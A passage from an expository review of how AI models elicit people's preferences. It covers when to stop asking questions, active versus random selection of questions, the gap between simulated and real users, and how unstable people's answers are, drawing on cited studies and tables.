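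Another policy is to stop once the entropy of the belief falls below a threshold, or once the model's confidence rises above a threshold. This adapts to the person but doesn't account for the stakes. A level of confidence high enough for recommending an article may be far too low for choosing a medical treatment. If the threshold applies to the entropy of the predicted answers, noise can also keep the elicitor from ever reaching it, as with the reader whose decision to open opinion columns depends on mood.

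*VISTA* (2026), a system that infers people's values from survey answers, deals with noise by stopping when the best remaining question would provide less than a set fraction of the information that the best question offered at the start. The number of questions can therefore vary from person to person, but the fraction doesn't depend on the cost of an answer or the importance of the decision.

Dong and colleagues compared fixed budgets, confidence thresholds and the value of information in a guessing game with low and high stakes. Identifying the right animal out of 100 was worth 1 point, and diagnosing the right disease out of 15 was worth 10. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores after deducting points for the questions it asked.

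| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Score using value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Stop at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The best alternative depended on the cost, and the researchers identified it only after trying nine settings. The value of information needed no such tuning and still did better at the three lower costs, but at the highest cost it did worse than asking nothing. The program must have overestimated what its questions were worth, because accurate estimates would have led it to stop sooner. It relied on probabilities stated by the model, which were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

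*Rational Clarification* tested a similar system, REVOIR, on questions with several possible meanings. With GPT-5.4-mini, a method using an entropy threshold and a version that maximised information gain were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Both alternatives could keep asking about differences that barely affected the response.

REVOIR also planned meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the current user's preferences, about six points more than an assistant that always asked. Without the examples, it only matched that assistant, though it asked about one-eleventh as many questions.

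A system can sometimes learn a person's preferences with less effort from them by acting than by asking. A reader can skip an unsuitable article in a second, and the system may learn as much from showing one as from asking a question. When simulated users could correct a response, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell. The total rose for the other methods tested with the same model. Acting without asking first suits recommendations better than purchases or medical decisions, where a mistake may be expensive or permanent.

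Longer reasoning did not help GPT-5.4-mini decide when to ask a question. With its reasoning effort set above low and no explicit rule, it asked very few questions. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its response instead of checking whether it needed more information.

### Asking, changing a requirement or acting

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, a study from October 2026, tested whether models know when missing information matters. They used a rule without probabilities or costs:

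- Act if one option is acceptable under every preference the person might have.
- Ask if every possible preference has an acceptable option but no single option suits them all.
- Propose the cheapest permitted change to the requirements if no option satisfies them.

In the coaching example, the elicitor should follow the rule and recommend the guide when it is the better choice for both kinds of player. More questions about preferences can't fix an impossible request. If a reader wants a detailed analysis of a whole tournament in under 100 words and no such article exists, the elicitor should suggest a longer limit.

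The rule is more cautious than one based on the value of information. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reader is a club player who would enjoy the match report 60% of the time and the guide 30% of the time. Under the rule, the model would ask, even though the answer would raise the chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points. That caution may make sense when a mistake would be serious, but here the question would waste the reader's time.

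Li, Lin and colleagues gave models 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and forming stable matches. In half of the tasks, the model already had enough information to act. GPT-6-Astra made 321 errors, 303 of them on these tasks. It got 14% of these tasks wrong, compared with under 1% of the tasks that required a question or a change. Claude-5-Sonnet made 551 errors, 468 of them when it should have acted.

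Much of this tendency may come from the prompt. A separate test used 540 pairs of similar tasks, in which one task called for action and the other for a question or a change. GPT-6-Astra got both tasks right in 77% of pairs, and in 98% when the prompt spelled out what each kind of response had to contain. Claude-5-Sonnet and Gemini-3.1-Pro also improved. A designer should therefore check the prompt before concluding that a model asks too readily.

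### People who stop answering

A model may plan ten questions, but the person can leave after three. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could prepare a model for this. They removed details from descriptions of photographs and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user. They trained one version with a patient user who answered everything and another with an impatient user who could stop at any point, hoping the second would learn to ask the most valuable questions first.

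With patient users, both versions recovered over 76% of the missing details, compared with 28% for the untrained model. But training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient too. In that test, the version trained with impatient users recovered 66% of the details, compared with 69% for the version trained with patient users. This may be because the reward counted every detail equally, so training did little to teach the model which ones to ask about first.

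The trained models also stopped too early when they could choose how many questions to ask. They recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per missing detail. Both had been trained with a fixed number of questions, so their training never included deciding when to stop.

The researchers then tested the patient-trained version with 76 people. Each person described a picture so that an image generator could reproduce it, and could answer up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. With the trained model, the final images were closer to the originals, even though people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9. They also finished in 440 seconds instead of 534.

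Each exchange took more effort, though. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267. Counting only the questions would exaggerate how much work the training saved. As in the furniture experiment, people could look at the target while they answered. Someone describing their own preferences has no picture to look at, and may stop because they don't know the answer rather than because they have run out of patience.

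## Testing whether the learned preferences hold in new cases

However many questions a person answers, the elicitor will mostly use the answers to predict choices it never asked about. These predictions may have to stay accurate when the cases, the person or the model changes, and each kind of change needs a separate test.

| What changes | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The cases | The tennis reader's answers have to predict which of next month's articles they will open | Articles picked at random, judged by the same reader |
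| The person | Patterns learned from earlier readers have to fit a new one | People whose answers played no part in building the system |
| The model | A newer model takes over reading the transcripts | The same transcripts, given to the second model |

Success on one test is weak evidence of success on another. In the GATE study, open questions did well on the email task when GPT-4 made the predictions but fell behind when GPT-4o made them from the same transcripts. The Llama model that learned to question new simulated users about films was no use on a puzzle it had not trained on.

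### Why chosen answers are a biased sample

Suppose the tennis reader opens any article of up to 600 words, and 80% of the site's articles are that short. A halving search asks mainly about articles close to the limit, so about half the answers will be yes. An estimate from the transcript of how often the reader opens articles would therefore be about 50% instead of 80%.

This bias doesn't harm a Bayesian program if one of its hypotheses is correct. The program chooses each question using only the earlier answers, so the choice adds no evidence about the reader, and Bayes' rule gives the right result. The bias matters if a model treats the answers as typical, or if every hypothesis is wrong. In the second case, the program settles on the hypothesis that best fits the answers to the questions it asked, which may fit other cases badly.

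Chosen examples also tend to suit the model that chose them. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, 2018) had three kinds of text classifier select their own training sentences from four datasets, then trained each classifier on the others' selections. Classifiers did better with their own selections than with the same number of random sentences in 61% of comparisons, but better with another classifier's selections than with random sentences in only 37.5%. In one test of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, a recurrent neural network reached 87.6% accuracy with its own selections, 86.7% with random sentences and 85.8% with a convolutional network's selections.

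The results were better for finding names in text, where selected sentences almost always worked better than random ones, whichever model had selected them. So the problem depends on the task, and a designer can't easily predict which tasks it will affect. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) points out that the problem matters in practice because datasets are often used for longer than the models that helped collect them.

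A transcript in ordinary language probably depends less on one model than a set of labels does, because any language model can read it. But the GPT-4o result shows that changing the model can still change which questions look best.

### When the true preference is missing

Suppose the tennis reader is choosing articles for their daughter and wants anything suitable for a beginner. The elicitor has only two hypotheses, that the reader likes humour and that they like serious writing, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The site publishes equal numbers of four kinds of article. The table shows the chance that the reader would open each kind under each hypothesis and in reality.

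| Article | Likes humour | Likes serious writing | Actual reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Satirical column | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Beginner's guide | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Tactical analysis | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The hypotheses' predictions differ most for cartoons. Asking about one has an expected information gain of 0.53 bits, compared with 0.12 for any other kind of article, and cartoons remain the best choice whatever the reader answers. If the elicitor asks about four cartoons and the reader says yes to all of them, each yes multiplies the odds in favour of humour by nine, bringing them to 6,561 to 1, a probability of 99.98%.

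The elicitor now predicts that the reader will open cartoons and satire and skip everything else. It will be right 90% of the time about cartoons and tactical analysis, but only 10% of the time about satire and beginner's guides. Overall, it will be right half the time, no better than tossing a coin. The elicitor can't detect the problem from its own questions, because it predicts a yes to 90% of cartoons and the reader says yes to 90% of them.

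Random questions would not supply the missing hypothesis either, but they would show that something was wrong. If the elicitor asked about one article of each kind and got the most likely answers, the probability of humour would rise only to 79%, and two of the four answers would contradict it. Over 20 random articles, the elicitor would make about ten wrong predictions, while its own probabilities imply about five.

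Adding members to the committee helps only if one of them accounts for the daughter, and language models tend to share assumptions, so they may all leave her out. Theoretical guarantees often assume that this doesn't happen. For example, in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) prove that their method will, with high probability, learn to predict every comparison correctly from a nearly minimal number of answers, but they assume that some setting of their model matches the person's true preferences.

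### When selection corrects a misleading sample

Choosing which examples to ask about can also fix a biased sample. If every article the reader has opened so far was both short and funny, asking about a long, funny one would help show which feature mattered.

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested this with photographs of birds. The task was to tell land birds from water birds, but 95% of the birds in the training pool appeared against a matching background. A classifier could therefore do well in training by using only the background. In the test images, half the backgrounds did not match.

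Uncertainty sampling raised average test accuracy by 11 percentage points over random selection, and by 25 points on the mismatched images. It matched random selection's final accuracy with a fifth as many labels. It also picked far more mismatched images than random selection would have, even though the program had no labels for the backgrounds. On three other datasets, of street scenes, wildlife photographs and product reviews, random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling.

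Without pretraining, uncertainty sampling either gave no advantage on these image tasks or made results worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that the pretrained models already represented birds and backgrounds as separate features, which probably helped them recognise the unusual combinations.

This may explain why selection helped with the birds but failed in the example with the daughter. The image models could represent the distinction that mattered, but neither of the elicitor's hypotheses included an article's difficulty. A language model can distinguish a beginner's guide from a tactical analysis, so an elicitor that lets the model write new hypotheses has a better chance of capturing that difference than one with a fixed list. This is an extrapolation, since Tamkin and colleagues did not study individual people's preferences.

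### Chosen and random comparisons in model training

The largest tests of selection on preference data come from training AI models on comparisons, so they don't directly test open-ended questions. In most of them, the goal is also to learn one standard for everybody rather than one person's taste.

An early example is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players using people's comparisons of short video clips. Three reward models predicted which clip in each pair a person would prefer. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the models' predictions varied most.

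Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with pairs chosen at random instead of by disagreement, using simulated answers. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement did worse. They called their rule a crude approximation and suggested choosing pairs by the expected value of information instead.

When the clips were recorded also mattered. If all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model learned nothing about situations that arose later. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not score, so the rallies went on indefinitely. An elicitor that asks only about articles from last year could have the same problem when the site changes.

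*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., March 2026) compared selection rules on a much larger scale. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a rule picked two of them, and another language model judged which was better. The researchers used the results to fine-tune a model to write better responses and to train a reward model to predict which responses are better. The table shows the improvement in benchmark scores, which run from 0 to 1.

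| Rule | Pair it looks for | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain in predicting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose outcome is most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that are both likely to be good | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | One response likely to be good and one likely to be bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
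| DeltaQwen | Always the same large model and the same small one | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below about 0.008 in the fine-tuning column and 0.02 in the prediction column as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was clearly worse than choosing at random for fine-tuning, and at most marginally better for predicting preferences. The prediction result matters more for an elicitor, whose job is to predict preferences.

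Rules that selected pairs with large gaps in quality beat random selection on both measures. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random ones. DeltaQwen did best at fine-tuning but worst at prediction, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the lack of variety in its pairs.

A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported a much less favourable result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which studied online preference optimisation, where a model learns from comparisons of its own latest responses. Their active method picked the prompts with the most uncertain responses, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in quality by the model's own estimate. Automated judges preferred the resulting model little or no more often than one trained on random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

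Active selection made training more stable for one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it learned from pairs picked at random for a weak judge to label, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 12 percentage points, because some runs collapsed. With the active method, accuracy fell by less than half a point. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models of up to seven billion parameters, so other methods or larger models might give different results.

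The most relevant evidence on human answers comes from a September 2026 study of simulated robots and mazes. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. After a small starting set, each version selected 60 comparisons to learn from, either by expected information gain or at random.

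With simulated answers, selecting comparisons by information gain clearly helped three of the five methods, most of all an ensemble of five neural networks. It made no significant difference to the other two. One of these was Zhou and Biyik's own method, which was among the best at learning from random comparisons. When they used disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, selection no longer helped their method at all.

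With real answers from a crowd of annotators, none of the five methods did better with chosen comparisons than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which their method can't represent because it assumes a single annotator. This would be another case of a missing hypothesis. The program would treat two people's contradictory answers as evidence about one person, then choose its next question using a belief that fitted neither. Careless answers could also explain the poor results, and the study doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

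### What could reconcile the results

One likely reason for the disagreement is how much the options varied. Melikidze and colleagues chose from the responses of 30 models of very different quality, so a good rule had large differences to choose among. Oh and colleagues chose from one model's responses, which were probably much more alike. The GATE comparison of selection rules, which found no significant differences, also used a pool that the researchers had already narrowed to a few hundred varied articles.

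The usefulness of a comparison also depends on its purpose. Zhao and Jun recommend asking about near-ties, where it is unclear which option the person prefers, while Melikidze and colleagues got their best results from large gaps. For fine-tuning, a clear contrast between a good response and a bad one gives the model a less noisy example. For predicting a person's choices, confirming an obvious preference adds little information, so near-ties should be more useful if the person answers them consistently. But large gaps also worked best for prediction in Melikidze and colleagues' test, so purpose can't be the whole explanation. Their rules selected pairs with the largest *plausible* gap, which favours responses whose quality is still uncertain and so combines contrast with some exploration.

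Finally, the source of the answers matters, because a single automated judge or simulated annotator applies roughly one standard, while people in a crowd apply different ones. A model that questions only one person avoids conflict between annotators, so the crowd result may be too pessimistic for it. However, one person can also answer inconsistently, and no study here varied these factors one at a time. For now, a designer has little reason to assume, without testing, that choosing questions by uncertainty will beat choosing them at random.

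### Scoring questions by the predictions they improve

Selecting questions by expected information gain can waste questions on topics that never affect a prediction, such as racket reviews on a site that publishes none. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) found that in an artificial task with 100,000 examples to choose from, selecting by information gain did far worse than selecting at random. It kept selecting extreme examples, which revealed a lot about the model but hardly resembled the test cases. Larger pools made the problem worse because they contained more such examples.

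Their remedy is to measure how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about the cases the system will face. For a question x, the score is

score(x) = average over target cases of [H(y\*) − expected H(y\*) after the answer to x]

where y\* is the person's unknown answer about a target case, drawn at random from the cases that matter.

Suppose 40% of the site's articles are match reports and 1% are about real tennis, the old indoor game. The elicitor is uncertain whether the reader likes either, and the two preferences are unrelated. Answers reflect the reader's preference 90% of the time for match reports and 95% for real tennis.

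| Question about | Expected information gain | Prediction-oriented score |
|---|---|---|
| Match reports | 0.53 bits | 0.128 bits |
| Real tennis | 0.71 bits | 0.005 bits |

The question about real tennis has the higher ordinary information gain because its answer is more reliable. But the prediction-oriented score is more than 20 times as high for the question about match reports, because the reader will see far more match reports.

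In Bickford Smith and colleagues' experiments, the new score always matched or beat ordinary information gain. Its advantage was greatest when much of the pool was irrelevant, for example when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. It kept most of this advantage even when the program did not know the target cases and had to sample them from the pool.

*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to work by David MacKay in 1992, and Wang and colleagues' method of predicting answers to unanswered questions applies the same principle to people. Using it adds a moderate amount of computation. With 15 hypotheses and 20 target articles, a program needs 300 more estimates from the language model, but it can reuse them for every candidate question until the hypotheses change.

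*Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that the score does not measure how much an answer would help the program set its model's hyperparameters, the general settings that also shape its predictions. The score would not help with the missing daughter either. Cartoons would still score highest because they best separate the two hypotheses that the elicitor uses to predict everything else.

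### A random baseline and a held-out test

To detect a missing preference, a designer has to compare the predictions with answers that the elicitor did not choose. For an article recommender, the test could work as follows:

1. Before running any interviews, set aside a random sample of, say, 30 articles from those the site will actually offer.
2. Randomly assign people to an elicitor that scores its questions or to a random baseline that picks from the same candidate questions. Keep everything else the same, including the time limit and the model that makes the predictions.
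3. After the interview, have each person judge the 30 articles without seeing any predictions.
4. Compare the two groups' accuracy with each other and with always guessing the most common answer. Check the confidence of the predictions too, since an elicitor that is 99% sure and right half the time needs new hypotheses rather than more questions.
5. Repeat the predictions with a second model, using the same transcripts.

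Using the same candidate questions in step 2 separates the benefit of scoring them from the benefit of having a good model write them. It also makes the test possible for open questions, because nobody has to define a random question from scratch. If the elicitor learned from earlier people's answers, none of those people should be in the test.

Thirty articles are too few to judge the elicitor on one person. If the true accuracy is 80%, the measured figure will typically be off by about seven percentage points by chance. Averaging over people solves this, but it takes more people than most studies have used. If people's true accuracies also vary by about ten points, a study with 100 people per group could reliably detect a difference of about five points between the groups, while one with 30 per group could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more.

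A random sample can also miss rare cases. If 2% of the articles are of a kind that matters a lot to some readers, a sample of 30 will contain none of them more than half the time. The designer can include more of these articles and give each one less weight in the average, so that the result still reflects what the site publishes.

Lowell and colleagues object that checking active learning this way defeats its purpose, because the check requires the extra random labels that selection was meant to save. They add that an early advantage over random selection may not last. The objection is strong for someone labelling a single dataset but weaker for an elicitor, which the designer can test on a few hundred people and then use with many thousands. The designer has to repeat the test when the model, the articles or the readers change, and asking a few random questions in ordinary use would help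 to show when that has happened.

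## Checking reliability with real people

A held-out test with a few hundred people takes time and money, so researchers mostly test elicitors on simulated users. The main results for BED-LLM, CAPE, PEBOL and GUIDE all come from language models playing people. Most research on personalisation also relies on simulated users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 personalisation papers from a leading 2025 conference and found only two that tested a system with its real end users.

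Simulated users are cheap, and a researcher can test every method on exactly the same ones, which is hard to do with people. But they are also easier to question than people, and a method may work on them for that reason.

### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users varied less in their behaviour than the people did. They gave more information at the start, objected less often when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the results more favourably. Tests on such users will tend to overstate how well open questions in particular work, since people often give much shorter answers, like the one-word replies in the ProCompNav experiment.

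In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made an AI agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a designer can't correct for these errors by marking every result down by the same amount. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

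Checking the simulated users first may not help either. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers altered a simulated user so that it gave one chosen agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of four existing sets of checks detected the alteration. A similar bias could arise by accident when the same model plays both the user and the elicitor, since models tend to favour their own output.

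### The same people, real and simulated

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran one experiment twice, first with people and then with a simulated twin of each person. In 2023, 1,500 people had described how they wanted AI models to behave and had rated models' responses. Two years later, 530 of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model
- a version trained on everybody's ratings
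- a version that also learned from the person's own ratings
- a model with a description of the person in its prompt

Each person talked to all four models about four kinds of subject, such as their values or emotional wellbeing, and ranked the models for each subject. In the simulation, GPT-4o played each person using their demographic details and what they had written about themselves. It ranked either the real person's conversations or ones it had held itself.

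On average, people liked the individually trained model best, followed by the one trained on everybody's ratings, the ordinary model and the prompted one. GPT-4o produced the same order when it held its own conversations. When it judged people's conversations, it swapped the top two, which people had liked almost equally.

Predictions about individuals were much worse. In every row of this table, random choice would give about 25%.

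| | People | GPT-4o judging the person's conversations | GPT-4o judging its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the person's favourite model | 69% | 40% | 32% |
| Ranked the model in the first position best | 24% | 34% | 45% |
| Ranked the model in the last position best | 29% | 15% | 7% |

In 69% of cases, the model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first, so people were far from perfectly consistent even within one sitting. GPT-4o's strong preference for whichever option came first helps explain why the averages held up but the individual predictions did not. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order each time, so this bias cancelled out over many rankings but still distorted each one.

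The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. GPT-4o flattered the models more than people did (3.4 against 1.2 on a ten-point scale) and disclosed more about itself (3.9 against 2.5). It more often raised standard debates such as universal basic income, while only people brought up abortion or immigration to the UK. An elicitor tested on these twins would rarely encounter terse or awkward users.

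GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues simulated users with a simple method, so newer simulated users may do better. The experiment also compared models' responses rather than their questions, so it doesn't show whether simulated users would rank elicitors correctly, even on average.

### Benefits that people did not confirm

In their writing-style study, Gröner and Chiou found that learning from users' edits reduced later editing when the users were simulated, but they could not confirm this with people. GPT-4o summarised Wikipedia articles, and a user edited each summary to suit an audience, such as young children or busy managers. One method put the user's last five edits into the prompt as examples, and another kept a written list of preferences inferred from the edits. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods' summaries needed less editing than those from a system that learned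 nothing, and the amount of editing fell to this lower level after a single edit.

With people, the summaries did not significantly improve from the first article to the last when the system used examples. They did improve with the written list, but everyone in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences, so Gröner and Chiou did not trust the result. They concluded that neither method had helped. The simulated users' style was more extreme and more consistent than people's, so it was easier to learn. The summaries they edited for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for the ones people edited.

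This is weak evidence that the methods don't work on people. Only 30 of the 76 recruits remained in the analysis, in groups of 8 to 13, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Gröner and Chiou also excluded 16 people for leaving the first summary unchanged, some of whom may have liked it as it was.

Balepur and colleagues had a similar experience with a research assistant. It infers a scholar's interests from papers they choose, suggests ways to tailor a report, and writes the report. A model judging the suggestions on behalf of simulated scholars chose personalised ones over generic ones more than 90% of the time. In a pilot, five real users liked the two kinds about equally.

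Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each as they used the system. The scientists were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but their complaints revealed nine common flaws that the earlier automated tests had missed. For instance, a profile might include a statement about all of a person's work that applied to only a few papers, or a suggestion might narrow the report too much.

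Balepur and colleagues tested whether four models could predict these complaints. They gave the models the same information the users had, a definition of each flaw and six examples. The test set had two outputs that the user liked for every one they disliked, so always guessing "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that. A judge trained for this task might do better, but researchers normally use judges like these.

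The most reliable conclusion in these studies was a ranking averaged over hundreds of people. Estimates of how much a method helps, and of what a particular person will like, were much less reliable. The purpose of an elicitor is to estimate what a particular person will like, so good results with simulated users are mainly a reason to try it on people.

### When the question shapes the preference

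Real people may not have a preference until somebody asks. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews two decades of experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced different preferences. He thinks this view of preferences best fits the evidence.

The best-known experiment is one that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

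| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, but many gamblers' preference depended on whether they were choosing or pricing. When they had to choose, about half picked each bet. When they later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

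Slovic's explanation is that people give more weight to whatever matches the form of the answer. A price is an amount of money, so setting one draws attention to the 79 chips. In a later experiment, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money. Economists tried to eliminate the effect by raising the stakes and explaining the task better, but it mostly persisted. It went away only in markets where people got repeated feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency.

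An elicitor can cause the same problem by switching between kinds of question. The tennis reader may think about an article's length when asked how many minutes they would spend on it, but about the subject when asked to choose between two articles. Combining both answers in one belief, as GUIDE does with statements and comparisons, requires assuming that they measure the same thing.

The options in a question can have a similar effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into political opinions, which suggests that people hold many considerations about a subject and answer from whichever come to mind. If the elicitor asks whether the reader prefers funny or serious articles, the reader will judge by tone, even if they normally choose articles by player. GATE's check for shifted preferences compared only group averages, so it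 could have missed such effects.

People's answers can also change with the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings of how harmful requests were, including three pairs of requests with nearly the same meaning. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it. However, three pairs is a very small sample, and some of these people may have misread a request or seen a real difference between the two versions.

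The evidence on order is more reassuring, because order seems to affect real users much less than simulated ones. In *PRISM-X*, people favoured the last position only slightly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found no clear effect when researchers shuffled the list of qualities that people rated for importance.

### How often people change their answers

People may answer the same question differently when asked it again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had 404 people decide which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats.

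On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient, and less so when the details were evenly split. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, an earlier and smaller set of studies, found that answers changed 10% to 18% of the time on controversial cases.

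This inconsistency limits how accurate any elicitor can be. If a person departs from their usual answer 20% of the time for no predictable reason, even a program that knows the usual answer will be right only 80% of the time. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices, and the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The models for the least stable group also tended to get worse over time.

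Some answers may not reflect a preference. In the original PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. People used a slider with the numbers hidden, so small differences would mean little, but these ratings covered almost the whole scale. The person probably had no opinion about the reply and moved the slider because the task required it.

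Broad statements seem to last longer. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of people agreed that what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. But they had the old statement in front of them, and agreeing with a reasonable paragraph is much easier than writing the same one again. A person can also keep a general principle but be unsure about cases where it conflicts with another.

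### Whether a considered answer is a better guide

If questions help people form their preferences, that could be a reason to ask them. Someone who has never thought about what they want from tennis articles may give a careless first answer and a better one after comparing a few examples. In that case, the elicitor should aim for the considered answer, and a change of mind during the interview may be a sign of progress.

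Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, provide some support for this. They asked 84 students to compare annoying noises, which nobody was likely to have settled views about. Students earned points worth money for listening, and the noises varied in loudness, length and number of points. Some students first read descriptions of the noises or listened to them. Others made easy choices, in which one noise was plainly the better deal, or hard ones, in which a louder noise might earn them more. Preferences settled fastest among the students who made hard choices. In two further studies, making choices, and making them repeatedly, also led to steadier preferences.

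However, a preference can be stable without being well considered. Many participants in the kidney study relied on fewer patient details as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or may have got tired and taken a short cut. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons. An early question could also steer someone towards a view that they then repeat to appear consistent.

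Which answer is better also depends on its use. A site that wants to predict what the tennis reader will click on while waiting for a bus should probably use the first reaction, because the click will also be a quick reaction. For a policy on allocating kidneys, there is much more reason to use the considered answer. The designer has to decide which kind of answer the elicitor is meant to find, because a single test can't reward it for matching both when they differ.

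### Why satisfaction is not enough

Asking people whether they are happy with the result can't replace these checks. Zheng and colleagues showed why in an experiment that gave 180 people partly faulty recommendations, with or without clarifying questions first.

| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that the assistant understood them, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
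| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions raised acceptance of correct and faulty recommendations by similar amounts, so people seem to have become more willing to accept any recommendation rather than worse at telling good ones from bad. Some of the increase was justified, because the recommendations now took account of people's answers. For example, people requested fewer changes based on personal taste. But they also felt less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant did not change significantly.

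The questions did the most harm on the topics they covered. People accepted 60% of the recommendations with an error in a part of the decision they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. They pointed out the error in 23% of cases when they had been asked about that part, and in 37% when they hadn't. For instance, someone who had said they would install a smart lock themselves might get a plan for doing so that missed their one-week deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes the matter feel settled, or that people relax when they see their own choice in the text, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, the assistant should check its work most carefully on the topics it has asked about.

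In *PRISM-X*, people gave higher ratings to models that flattered them, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for the length of the conversation. Every extra 100 characters in a model's first response also multiplied the odds of someone choosing it by about 1.6. An elicitor tuned for satisfaction could therefore learn to be long-winded and agreeable without learning what people want.

### A checking procedure

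A more reliable check combines four things, all of which a designer can add to an ordinary interview.

The elicitor should ask a few questions again in a different form, as long after the first time as possible. It can swap the order of the options, or replace "Would you read this?" with a choice between two articles. Repeating the exact wording would catch careless answers but miss the effects of the wording, because those would push both answers the same way.

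The repeats also show how accurate the predictions could be. Suppose two answers to the same yes/no question differ 18% of the time. If people depart from their usual answer independently at a rate p, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so p is 10% and the best possible accuracy is 90%. If 100 people each repeat two questions, the estimate of 18% will typically be off by about three percentage points. That is precise enough to judge an elicitor, but two repeats reveal little about any one person.

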